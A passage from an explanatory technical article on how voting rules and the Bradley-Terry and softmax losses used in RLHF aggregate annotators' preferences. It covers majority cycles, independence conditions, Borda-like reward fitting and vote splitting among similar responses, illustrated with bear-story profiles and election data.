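Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next choice on each ranking. Here it eliminates C. Four of C's votes go to A and two go to B, so A wins by 12 to 11. Conitzer and colleagues give the full ranking as ABC. If the model had not written B, C would have beaten A by 15 to 8, so removing B, a losing response, changes the winner from A to C.

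Counting over the full pool also violates independence of infeasible alternatives. Suppose the 4 ACB annotators decide that C is the best story and switch to CAB. The first-place votes are then 4 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. A is eliminated first, its 4 votes go to B, and B beats C by 13 to 10. B now finishes above A instead of below it, although no annotator has changed the order in which they rank those two.

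*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) describes a real case without a cycle, Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. Mary Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. But Begich would have beaten either opponent alone, so he would have won if Palin had not stood. About 101,000 voters ranked him above Palin, and about 64,000 ranked her above him. Against Peltola, the ballots in the paper's table add up to 87,888 for Begich and 79,446 for Peltola, though the figure for Begich in the text is 93,052.

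With three candidates, instant runoff is still safer than plurality. If the candidate with the most first places would also beat each of the others head to head, it survives the first elimination and wins the runoff. So whenever removing a loser cannot change the plurality result, it cannot change the instant-runoff result either. The reverse is false, as the example shows once the 9 BCA annotators have switched to BAC. A then beats both other stories head to head and wins under instant runoff, but plurality still picks B by 9 to 8 and would pick A if C were removed.

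### Rules that use majority comparisons

Under the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority comparisons they win, each story in the 23-annotator profile wins one, so all three tie. If C is missing, A alone wins. B is therefore among the winners in the larger set but not in the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency. If the developer counts over the full pool, A and B tie until the 9 BCA annotators switch to BAC. A then wins two comparisons and B wins one.

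Ranked pairs takes the majorities in order of size and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts C over A (15 to 8), then B over C (13 to 10), and rejects A over B (12 to 11), so the ranking is BCA. If C is removed, the only majority left is A over B, and A wins. When the full pool is counted, the same switch from BCA to BAC turns C's win over A into a 17 to 6 defeat. This removes the cycle, and the ranking becomes ABC, with A now above B.

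Simple pairwise majority decides each of the three pairs separately, so it satisfies pairwise independence and independence of infeasible alternatives for every pair, whichever way the developer counts. The three majority verdicts form a cycle, so they don't identify a best story. Any procedure for breaking the cycle, such as dropping the narrowest majority, makes the order of one pair depend on the third story again.

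The other rules also violate independence on this cycle, because plurality, narrow Borda, instant runoff, Copeland and ranked pairs all reduce to a majority vote when there are only two responses. With all three stories, plurality and ranked pairs choose B, Borda chooses C, instant runoff chooses A and Copeland declares a tie. Each single winner loses if one of the other stories is removed, and that story is different for A, B and C.

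The rules differ more when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in majority comparisons. Copeland and ranked pairs always choose it, and they keep choosing it when other responses are removed, because it still beats all that remain. Plurality, Borda and instant runoff don't guarantee either, as the two bear-story examples without a cycle and the Alaska election show.

### Protection against responses outside the Smith set

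Some majority-based rules keep part of this protection when there is a cycle. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. It contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, but in the 23-annotator profile it contains all three stories. A rule has Smith-set independence if adding or removing a response outside the Smith set never changes the winner.

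Suppose the model writes a fourth story, D, that loses to each of the others by a wide margin. The table shows three ways a few annotators could rank D while everyone else ranks it last.

| Rule | Annotators who don't put D last | Winner without D | Winner with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 of the BCA annotators put D first | B | A |
| Borda | 2 of the BCA annotators put D between B and C | C | B |
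| Instant runoff | The 4 ABC annotators and 1 ACB annotator put D first | A | B |

In the plurality example, D takes 2 first places from B, which drops to 7 and falls behind A's 8. In the Borda example, all 23 annotators rank B above D but only 21 rank C above D, so B finishes with 47 points and C with 46. Adding a response is less likely to change the result under instant runoff, because a response with very few first places is eliminated early and its votes go to the responses that would have had them without it. To change the result, D has to outlast a stronger story. With 5 first places, it outlasts A, which has only 3 left. A's votes go to C, D is eliminated next, and most of D's votes go to B, which beats C by 13 to 10.

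Copeland and ranked pairs give the same result with or without D in all three cases. Under Copeland, adding D gives A, B and C one more win each, so their tie remains. Under ranked pairs, no cycle can pass through D because it beats none of the other stories, so the rule accepts the same majorities among A, B and C as before. A developer can give any other rule the same protection by discarding every response outside the Smith set before counting.

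This helps with the occasional bad sample, such as a bear story that wanders off the subject, but not with a good one. Suppose the model has written only A and B, and A wins, so the Smith set is A alone. Now add C, which beats A but loses to B. The Smith set grows to include all three, and B becomes the winner under ranked pairs, so C has changed the result without winning. The guarantee would have applied only if C could not beat A, directly or through a chain of majorities.

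A developer also needs to know the majority's preference on every pair of responses to identify the Smith set. A jury that ranks all the responses to a prompt provides this information, but scattered comparisons by single annotators do not.

### How often simulated profiles fail

In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, Pandit and Cutrone (2023) estimated how often 13 rules violate pairwise independence under two simple models of opinion. Under impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Under impartial anonymous culture, every way of distributing the voters among the rankings is equally likely, which produces lopsided electorates more often.

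They generated 10,000 profiles for each combination of rule, model, number of voters and number of alternatives. For every pair of alternatives in a profile, they drew 500 more profiles that kept the voters' preferences on that pair fixed. They recorded a violation if the rule ordered the pair differently in any of these.

Under impartial anonymous culture, with 10,000 voters and three alternatives, plurality and instant runoff failed in every profile and Copeland in nearly all. Borda failed in 84% of profiles and ranked pairs in 76%. With four alternatives, ranked pairs failed in 98.7% and the others in at least 99.9%. Under impartial culture, all five rules failed in every profile with 10,000 voters, even with three alternatives. Impartial culture divides a large electorate almost evenly among the rankings, so the margins between alternatives are small relative to the number of voters and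 easy to overturn.

These figures show that almost no profile is immune, but not that a modest change of opinion is likely to matter. The test makes 500 draws for each pair of alternatives, so a three-alternative profile has 1,500 chances to fail, and each draw can change many voters' opinions of the third alternative at once. The test also counts a change from a win to a tie as a failure. This makes Copeland fail more often, because it ties all three alternatives in a cycle, whereas ranked pairs reverses only the narrowest majority. The failure rates could also be too low, because 500 draws may miss a profile that would have changed the order.

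Pandit and Cutrone conclude that pairwise majority is the least likely to violate Arrow's conditions, because its only fault is that it sometimes gives no transitive ranking. With 10,000 voters under impartial anonymous culture, this happened in 6% of profiles with three alternatives, 24% with four and 67% with six. Part of its advantage comes from the test design, since they checked each profile only once for transitivity but searched hundreds of altered profiles for a single failure of independence. A rule that gives no transitive ranking of six responses two-thirds of the time would also be of little use for training a reward model.

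### How often removing a loser matters

Changing the candidate set is closer to what happens when a model writes a different batch of responses. In *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016) simulated at least 100,000 profiles per setting to measure how often removing losing alternatives changes the set of winners when the rule is reapplied to the reduced set.

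With 1,000 voters and four alternatives under impartial anonymous culture, this happened in about 33% of profiles for Borda and 9% for Copeland. For MaxiMin, which chooses the alternative whose worst majority defeat is smallest, they calculated a rate of about 16% as the number of voters grows without limit. They did not test ranked pairs, which picks the same winner as MaxiMin when there are three alternatives and no tied margins.

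Copeland's ties help it pass this test. In the 23-annotator profile, it declares all three stories winners. The test removes only losers, so it would record no problem, even though removing C leaves A as the only winner. Brandt and colleagues observe that rules which pick fewer winners are more likely to fail. A developer who must send a single response to the next stage of training would have to break Copeland's ties, and would probably see a higher failure rate.

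In small groups, results are worse with an even number of voters, because majority comparisons can tie and a Condorcet winner is less likely. With six alternatives, the rate for Copeland was 44% with 50 voters and 26% with 51. Preference annotation juries will usually be much smaller, so using an odd number of annotators is a simple precaution.

How voters' opinions are modelled affects the results at least as much as the choice of rule. Brandt and colleagues also tried a spatial model, which places voters and alternatives at random on a plane and assumes that voters prefer whatever is nearer. With four alternatives, the rates for Copeland and MaxiMin fell towards zero as the number of voters grew, but Borda's never went below 20%. Another model treats voters' rankings as noisy copies of one true ranking, an assumption similar to that of the Bradley-Terry model. There, the rates for all three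 rules fell towards zero. With many annotators, Borda therefore looks safe if they are trying to judge the same thing, but much less safe if they want different things.

Majority-based rules lose some of their advantage as candidate sets grow. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and spatial preferences, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but 59% with 50. InstructGPT's sets of four to nine responses are near the low end of that range, where a Condorcet winner is more likely to exist.

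### Evidence from real rankings

Real rankings contain fewer cycles than those from the simplest simulations. Brandt and colleagues examined 314 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Removing losers changed the result in 17 profiles for Borda (5.4%), 3 for Copeland and 1 for MaxiMin.

They also used about 11 million four-film elections that other researchers had built from Netflix users' ratings. Only 54,650 of these, about 0.5%, had no Condorcet winner. Among those, Copeland failed in 4,400, MaxiMin in 18,470 and Borda in 54,620. Copeland and MaxiMin cannot fail when there is a Condorcet winner, so their failure rates across all 11 million elections were about 0.04% and 0.17%. Borda can also fail when there is one, so its overall rate could be well above 0.5%.

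Instant runoff has similarly low figures in political elections. Graham-Squire and McCune collected ballots from 182 American elections in which nobody had a majority of first-place votes. They searched by computer for losing candidates whose removal would change the winner and found them in 3 elections, or 1.6%. They could not check every combination of losers in contests with many candidates, so they may have missed some. But including elections with a first-round majority, where removing losers can't change the winner, would lower the rate.

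One of the three elections has the same structure as the bear stories. In the 2021 race for Ward 2 of Minneapolis City Council, Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 4,056 to 4,037 in the final count, after Cam Gordon's elimination. But more voters ranked Arab above Gordon, by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon above Worlobah, by 3,708 to 3,635. Without Arab on the ballot, Gordon would have won. This was the only one of the 182 elections without a Condorcet winner.

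*The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) uses Scottish ballots to compare voting rules for elections that fill several seats. Under Scotland's own system, which extends instant runoff to several seats, 49 of 3,473 elected candidates (1.4%) would have lost their seats if some losing candidate had not stood. The losing candidates who changed the result under Borda tended to be weaker than those who did so under some variants of the Scottish system. This is consistent with story D, where two annotators were enough for a very unpopular response to determine the Borda winner.

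These figures aren't estimates for preference data, since none comes from annotators' rankings of a model's responses. Political parties and voters differ along a few familiar dimensions, and Netflix users chose which films to watch and rate. Responses to a prompt may be nearly identical or may differ in accuracy, length and tone at once. The low rates are still a reason not to assume that cycles are common. They give less reason for confidence in Borda, which can fail without a cycle and did worst in both datasets that Brandt and colleagues examined.

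### The rules and conditions side by side

In the table, contraction consistency holds for full-pool counts only while the pool stays the same. If the model had written one more response and the annotators had ranked it, the new count could have changed the order of A and B.

| Rule | Responses in the count | Independence of infeasible alternatives | Pairwise independence | Contraction consistency | Smith-set independence |
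|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, instant runoff | Sampled set only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plurality, Borda, instant runoff | Full pool, then filtered | No | No | Yes, for a fixed pool | No |
| Copeland, ranked pairs | Sampled set only | Yes | No | No, but safe if there is a Condorcet winner | Yes |
| Copeland, ranked pairs | Full pool, then filtered | No | No | Yes, for a fixed pool | Only for the order of responses inside the pool's Smith set |
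| Pairwise majority | Either, with the same verdicts | Yes | Yes, but the verdicts may form a cycle | Yes, when a Condorcet winner exists; otherwise no choice | Yes, when a Condorcet winner exists; otherwise no choice |

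## Pairwise comparisons and the choice of opponents

Pairwise majority avoids these failures by keeping a separate verdict for each pair. Annotators for preference datasets also usually compare two responses at a time, but this format prevents only one kind of dependence, in which reading a third response changes someone's mind about the first two. An annotator who sees only stories A and B, for example, can't be influenced by story C.

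A reward model, though, gives A a single score, which has to account for A's results against B, C and every other story. The results against C therefore affect whether A scores above B, and their effect grows the more often C appears. The comparison distribution is the set of probabilities with which responses enter comparisons for a prompt. It usually reflects how often the sampling model writes each response, so it can change whenever the developer changes that model.

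### Why the fitted scores follow Borda

Take one prompt, and imagine that the developer has unlimited labels and can give each response any score, independently of the others. The developer forms each comparison from two independent draws, and $D(y)$ is the probability of drawing response $y$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and count a response drawn against itself as a tie, so that $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$. The Borda score of $y$ is then

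$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by this score.

1. The fit minimises the average loss, $-\sum_{y,z} D(y)D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$.
2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For any response with $D(y) > 0$, this means $D(y)\sum_z D(z)\,[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)] = 0$.
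3. Dividing by $D(y)$ gives $\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. The left side is the response's actual rate of winning, and the right side is the rate that the fitted scores predict.
4. Define $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t-r(z))$. This is the same function for every response, and it always increases with $t$. Since $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, a response has a higher Borda score exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

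Self-comparisons don't affect the fit, because they add the same amount to the loss whatever the scores are. The Borda score has to include them because otherwise each response would face a different mix of opponents, and $f$ would not be the same function for every response. If every response has an equal share, leaving out self-comparisons doesn't change the ranking.

The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it. These earlier writers assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2023. Later work on alignment, including *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), usually credits Siththaranjan and colleagues.

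Some papers shorten the result to the claim that RLHF implements the Borda count. For example, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the Borda score from positions in complete rankings, which gives every opponent equal weight. The claim is correct if the developer compares all pairs equally often, as happens when annotators rank a whole set and the developer splits the rankings into pairs. In general, each opponent's weight is proportional to its share of the comparison distribution.

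### How C's share decides between A and B

In the 23-annotator profile, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Let $d$ be C's share of the comparison distribution. However A and B divide the remaining share, the difference between their Borda scores is

$$\text{Borda}(A)-\text{Borda}(B) = (1-d)\left(\tfrac{12}{23}-\tfrac12\right) + d\left(\tfrac{8}{23}-\tfrac{13}{23}\right) = \frac{1-11d}{46}.$$

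So A scores above B exactly when $d$ is below 1/11, or about 9%. Replacing a sampling model that produces C 5% of the time with one that produces it 10% of the time reverses the learned order of A and B, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

By the same calculation, B ranks above C when A's share is below 3/11, and C ranks above A when B's share is below 7/11. Depending on the shares, the same 23 annotators can produce any of the six possible rankings.

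| A's share | B's share | C's share | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 5% | A, B, C |
| 28% | 65% | 7% | A, C, B |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | B, A, C |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | B, C, A |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | C, A, B |
| One third | One third | One third | C, B, A |

The threshold of 1/11 can also be expressed as a ratio of label counts. If annotators compare A with C as often as they compare B with C, A ranks above B only when they compare A with B more than five times as often as either of those pairs. A developer who labels all three pairs equally often will therefore learn that B is better than A, even though the majority prefers A to B.

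Tuning can turn this into a large difference in behaviour. When the developer compares only A and B, tuning with β at 10 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.4. With equal shares for all three stories, B leads A by about 0.23, and the same tuning multiplies the odds of B over A by about 10.

Repeated rounds of training can go in circles. Suppose in each round the developer samples from the newly tuned model and fits a new reward model to that round's comparisons alone. With equal shares, C scores highest, so the model learns to write it more often. Once C makes up 80% of the stories and the others 10% each, B scores highest. If B then grows to 90% and the others fall to 5% each, A scores highest, and if A grows to 90%, C does again. After each shift, the story that beats the model's most common one scores highest. Keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds would dampen the cycling.

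The profile contains a majority cycle, but the choice of opponents can change the ranking without one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Although a majority ranks blue first, the Borda count gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. The Borda count gives the three colours equal weight, and if green's share of the comparisons fell below 1/5, blue would score above red.

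These figures all assume that the two responses in each pair are independent draws. Developers may choose pairs in other ways, such as comparing every new story with one fixed reference story. The fitted scores then rank the new stories by how often each beats the reference. If C is the reference, B scores above A even though the data include no direct comparison of A with B. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues in which unequal numbers of comparisons per pair make the fitted order contradict a consistent majority ranking.

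Weighting opponents by how often the model writes them has some merit. The Borda score then measures how often a response would beat the model's typical output, which is reasonable to want to know before adjusting the model. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the idealised solution, tuning raises a response's probability by a larger factor the higher its Borda score. But this score describes a response relative to one model at one time. A developer who reuses the reward model with a different language model, or treats its scores as a lasting measure of what people want, is relying on opponents that may no longer be typical.

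When each response has its own free score, the fit still satisfies independence of infeasible alternatives, where the candidate set is the responses that enter comparisons. If the developer never samples C, its share is zero and the loss contains no term for it, so A scores above B whatever the annotators think of C. A neural reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so it isn't guaranteed to satisfy this condition.

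### When the choice of opponents stops mattering

If the Bradley-Terry model holds for the population, there are scores $s$ such that $P(y \succ z) = \sigma(s(y)-s(z))$ for every pair. Setting $r = s$ makes every predicted probability correct, so these scores minimise the loss under any comparison distribution. Sampling C more often therefore doesn't change the order of A and B or the gap between them when labels are unlimited, and when labels are limited it only changes how precisely the developer can estimate them.

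A weaker condition is enough to keep just the order stable. A scores at least as high as B under every comparison distribution exactly when A does at least as well as B against every response the developer might draw, including A and B themselves. If B did better than A against some opponent, a distribution concentrated on that opponent would put B ahead. In the bear-story profile, A beats B but does worse than B against C, so the sampling model can reverse their order.

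The Bradley-Terry model usually fails for a population with mixed tastes, even if it holds for every individual. Suppose every annotator follows the model exactly, but half give stories A, B and C scores of 3, 0 and −2, while the other half give them 0, 2 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, A beats B 54% of the time, A beats C 63% of the time and B beats C 81% of the time. A wins both of its majority comparisons, so there is no cycle. But B does much better than A against C, so if both face the same mix of opponents, A has the higher average win rate only while C makes up less than about 17% of that mix.

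In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe a simple test for this kind of misfit. The test adds the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. If one score per response fits all three pairs, the differences in score cancel and the sum is zero. The sum is about 1.03 for the two halves above and about 0.98 for the 23 bear-story annotators.

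Mixed populations don't always distort the ranking. If all annotators put A above B and B above C but some feel more strongly than others, the pooled choices generally don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. The ranking is still correct, because each annotator is more likely to choose A over any given opponent than to choose B over it. Problems arise when annotators disagree about which response is better, so the dependence on opponents is a minor concern for prompts with an agreed standard, such as arithmetic, and a more serious one for prompts on which people's tastes or values differ.

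### Replacing split votes with majority labels

Developers can change the implicit rule by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping only the majority choice. Every $P(y \succ z)$ in the loss then becomes 1 or 0, or 1/2 if the vote is tied. If they compare all pairs equally often and no votes are tied, a response's Borda score depends only on how many majority comparisons it wins, so the fitted rewards rank responses by the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues prove this equivalence and call the method Copeland RLHF.

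In the colour example, blue beats both other colours by 3 to 2, so it now scores highest. In the bear-story profile, each story wins one comparison, and the three scores are equal if all pairs appear equally often. Otherwise, the scores still depend on sampling, and A scores above B when C's share is below one third. The threshold was 1/11 before, and it has changed because A's narrow win over B now counts the same in the labels as C's clear win over A.

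When majority preferences contain no cycles or ties, using majority labels makes the ranking independent of how opponents are sampled. If the majority ranking puts A above B, then A beats B and everything that B beats. A therefore does at least as well as B against every opponent, and it scores higher under any comparison distribution that gives every response a nonzero probability.

The equivalence with Copeland requires the loss to have a finite minimum. It has none when a single response wins all its majority comparisons, because raising the winner's score always lowers the loss further. Halpern and colleagues assume in their theorem that a finite minimum exists. A developer can ensure that one does by adding a small penalty on the square of each score. If all pairs appear equally often, the scores still increase with the number of wins, because the penalty only adds another increasing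 term to the function $f$ in the proof.

Majority labels also have drawbacks. Besides discarding the size of each majority, they require several labels per pair, and a small group of annotators can easily get a close majority wrong. A majority of three annotators picked at random from the 23 would choose B over A about 47% of the time.

### The defence based on single labels

The Borda count can rank one response below another even when a majority prefers the first. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice despite following the Borda count because developers rarely pay for more than one label per pair. They assume that exactly one labeller compares each pair of distinct responses to a prompt. Different labellers may handle different pairs, and even one labeller's choices may form a cycle.

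Under this assumption, each recorded proportion is already 1 or 0, so ordinary reward modelling and Copeland RLHF are the same. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the fitted scores rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduce the whole majority ranking if the majorities are consistent. They also show that the fit can violate unanimity. For example, if the only three labels rank A above B, B above C and C above A, all three responses get the same score, even though every label comparing A and B favours A.

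The theorem is correct with the repair above, but its "majority" on each pair is a single person. It guarantees that the scores are consistent with the recorded labels, but not that those labels reflect what most annotators prefer. The example from the section on Borda, in which 12 annotators rank the stories ABC and 11 rank them BCA, shows how much the labels can differ from majority preferences. A is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others 12 to 11, and everyone prefers B to C. If a different random annotator labels each pair, the possible results are as follows.

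| What the three labels show | Probability | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| A beats both others | 27% | A |
| B beats both others | 48% | B |
| A cycle | 25% | All three tie |

The reward model identifies the winner in the labels whenever there is one. But that winner is B, which most of the annotators rank below A, more often than it is the true Condorcet winner.

The assumption also covers the procedure used for InstructGPT, in which one contractor ranks all of a prompt's responses. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the theorem implies only that a free fit reproduces that contractor's ranking. In the same example, A would come first 52% of the time and B 48%. Many public datasets contain just two responses per prompt, and for these the theorem implies only that the response labeled as better scores higher.

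None of this explains why RLHF succeeds with a population that disagrees. When annotators mostly agree, one label per pair usually matches the majority's preference, but Borda and Copeland will then usually give the same result. Xiao and colleagues call the favourable result "largely incidental", attribute it to labelling costs, and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several judgments per pair.

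### How likely majority cycles are

Cycles matter most for majority labels, because without cycles the choice of opponents doesn't affect those labels. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if no majority comparison is tied, a reward model can agree with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough.

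With three responses, cycles are fairly rare in their calculations. They sampled ways the population might be divided among the six possible rankings, treating every division as equally likely, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three annotators choose their rankings uniformly at random, the probability of a cycle among $n$ responses is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If we divide the responses into separate groups of three, then with three annotators each group independently has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. The chance that at least one group does is about 16% with nine responses and 85% with 100. The overall probability of a cycle is higher, because triples that span different groups can also form cycles. Nine responses contain 84 triples, of which between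 four and five form cycles on average.

Under the theorem, a cycle becomes certain as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues summarise it as applying to a growing pool of annotators, but adding annotators doesn't have the same effect. With three responses and uniformly random rankings, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three annotators to only about 8.8% with an unlimited number.

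Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to a model in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then ranks the remaining responses by repeating the process. If the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle still approaches one as responses are added, though the constants now depend on the number of annotators and the bounds.

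The paper concludes that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences, but its second model supports only a weaker claim. In that model, an annotator ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda$ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so one score per response describes the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel of annotators is a noisy sample of that population. If the number of responses stays fixed and their weights differ, the cycles disappear as the panel grows. The theorem shows that a few annotators can't produce consistent majorities over a very large number of responses, not that the population's own preferences are cyclic.

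The bounds on the weights also matter because, as responses are added within a fixed range of quality, more of them are nearly tied, and close contests easily form cycles. Liu and colleagues therefore find that even a favoured response is unlikely to remain a Condorcet winner. With three annotators, the probability that any Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They checked the predicted rate in simulations with 100 to 400 responses and three to six annotators. The favoured response had at most 1.65 times the weight of the others, so it would beat any given rival at most 62% of the time.

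The results for small sets apply to a prompt with four to nine sampled responses, where cycles should be uncommon if annotators largely agree. Cycles are almost certain among all the responses that a model could write, but many of them may be harmless. A reward model fails under Liu and colleagues' definition even if it reverses only a single majority of 51 to 49. Dong and colleagues require every majority in a cycle to exceed one half by a chosen margin, and this stricter definition is a better guide to how much a reward model loses by imposing a ranking.

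Preference datasets with one label per pair can't show how common such cycles are. If 84% of the population prefers A to B, 84% prefers B to C and 84% prefers A to C, and a different annotator labels each pair, the labels will form a cycle about 13% of the time, even though the majority preferences do not. Detecting a real cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and enough annotators on each pair to distinguish a true majority from chance.

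## Choosing the best of several responses

Annotators can also read several responses to a prompt and mark the best one. A single choice among four responses gives some information about all four. But a developer who trains on such choices has to assume something about how people choose from sets of different sizes, usually Luce's constant-ratio condition. This assumption does little harm when every set has two responses, but with larger sets it can lead a reward model to give its highest scores to the kind of response that fewer annotators prefer.

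### Dogs, cats and felines

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem using the words "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose that half of a group choose "dog" and half choose "cat" when those are the only options. If "feline", which means much the same as "cat", is added, the cat lovers will divide between "cat" and "feline" and the dog lovers will still choose "dog", so "dog" should keep its half. Under the constant-ratio condition, however, "dog" and "cat" must remain equally popular. If "dog" and "feline" are also equally popular, each word gets a third of the choices.

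Economists call this the red bus and blue bus problem. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, trace it to the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book.

The condition enters training through the loss. If an annotator picks response $y_c$ from a candidate set $S$, the standard loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{r(x,y)}}.$$

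The fraction, known as the softmax, is the predicted probability of the choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than each of two others, its predicted probability is about 58% and the loss is about 0.55. The ratio of the predicted probabilities of two responses $y$ and $z$ is $e^{r(x,y)-r(x,z)}$ regardless of the other responses in the set, which is Luce's condition.

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that independence of irrelevant alternatives is trivially true with only two options, because removing one leaves nothing to compare. A dataset of only pairs therefore can't show whether annotators satisfy it.

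### Two funny stories and a sad one

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer funny bear stories and 40% prefer sad ones, and each annotator picks at random among stories of their favourite kind. If the model writes one funny story and one sad one, the funny story wins 60% of the time, and the fitted scores correctly put it ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

If the model writes two funny stories and a sad one, the funny stories get 30% each and the sad one gets 40%. The loss is now smallest when the sad story scores ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, higher than each funny one. No annotator has changed their mind, but tuning with β at 10 would multiply the odds of the sad story over either funny one by about 18.

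This is the same vote splitting that affects plurality voting. When all annotators choose from one fixed set and each response has its own free score, the softmax fit reproduces the choice shares exactly, so it ranks responses by how many annotators put them first. For the 23-annotator profile, it would rank B above A and A above C. The scores correctly describe how often people choose each story from that set, but tuning wrongly uses them as a measure of which story people prefer.

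The example assumes two camps, each of which always chooses the same kind of story. Suppose instead that all annotators are alike, and each chooses a funny story over a sad one 60% of the time because the two are close in quality. If they satisfy the constant-ratio condition, the sad story gets 25% of the choices from the set of three, and the softmax fit is correct. Real annotators probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If the two funny stories are equally popular, the fit wrongly ranks the sad story above them once its share exceeds one third.

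### A threshold for the popular type

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. There are two types of response, and a share $p$ of annotators, more than half, favours the first type. All annotators choose at random among the responses of their favourite type, or among the whole set if it contains only one type. Each of the $K$ responses in a set is an independent draw, and it belongs to the first type with probability $q$. With unlimited data, the fitted reward is higher for the less popular type whenever $p$ is below a threshold $F$, which works out as

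$$F = \frac{q - q^K}{1 - q^K - (1-q)^K}.$$

The formula comes from asking what the softmax would predict if both types had equal scores.

1. A set that contains only one type gives no information about which type is better, so only mixed sets matter.
2. In a mixed set with $k$ responses of the first type, equal scores imply that one of those responses wins with probability $k/K$.
3. The average of $k/K$ over the mixed sets is $F$.
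4. The first type actually wins a share $p$ of the choices from mixed sets. If $p$ is less than $F$, it wins less often than equal scores predict, and training lowers its score.

If 80% of samples are funny and each set has three stories, 80% of the mixed sets contain two funny stories and 20% contain one. The average share of funny stories in a mixed set is therefore 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

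| Responses in the set | 60% of samples are the popular type | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.600 | 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.663 | 0.709 |
| 9 | 0.596 | 0.769 | 0.837 |

If 80% of samples are funny and 60% of annotators prefer funny stories, the funny type correctly scores higher with pairs. With sets of three, the two types tie because $p$ equals the threshold, and the theorem applies only when $p$ is strictly below it. With sets of four, the sad type scores about 0.30 higher.

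Writing more funny stories lowers their scores because annotators who prefer funny stories split their votes among more of them, while those who prefer sad stories usually have few to choose from. If a set has three funny stories and one sad one, all with equal scores, the softmax gives a 75% chance that a funny story wins. Funny stories actually win only 60% of the time, so training scores them lower than the sad one.

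As sets get larger, $F$ approaches $q$, and the popular type then comes out ahead only if its share of annotators exceeds its share of samples. But $F$ stays below $q$ when $q$ is between one half and 1, so if 60% of samples are funny and 60% of annotators like funny stories, the fit is right for sets of any size. The failure therefore occurs only if the model writes the popular type in a larger share of samples than the share of annotators who prefer it.

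Successful tuning produces such a model. A first reward model, trained on pairs, scores funny stories above sad ones, and tuning raises the share of funny stories in the samples to 80% or 90%. If the developer then asks annotators to choose the best of four responses from the tuned model, and fits a new reward model to those choices alone, it scores sad stories above funny ones.

### The Oppenheimer test

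Xu and colleagues also tested for the failure on text from real language models, using responses to a single prompt about Oppenheimer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses served as the two types, and simulated annotators made the choices for 800 training queries. When each query was a pair, the reward model reached about 70% accuracy on test data. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, its accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than chance for a choice between two responses.

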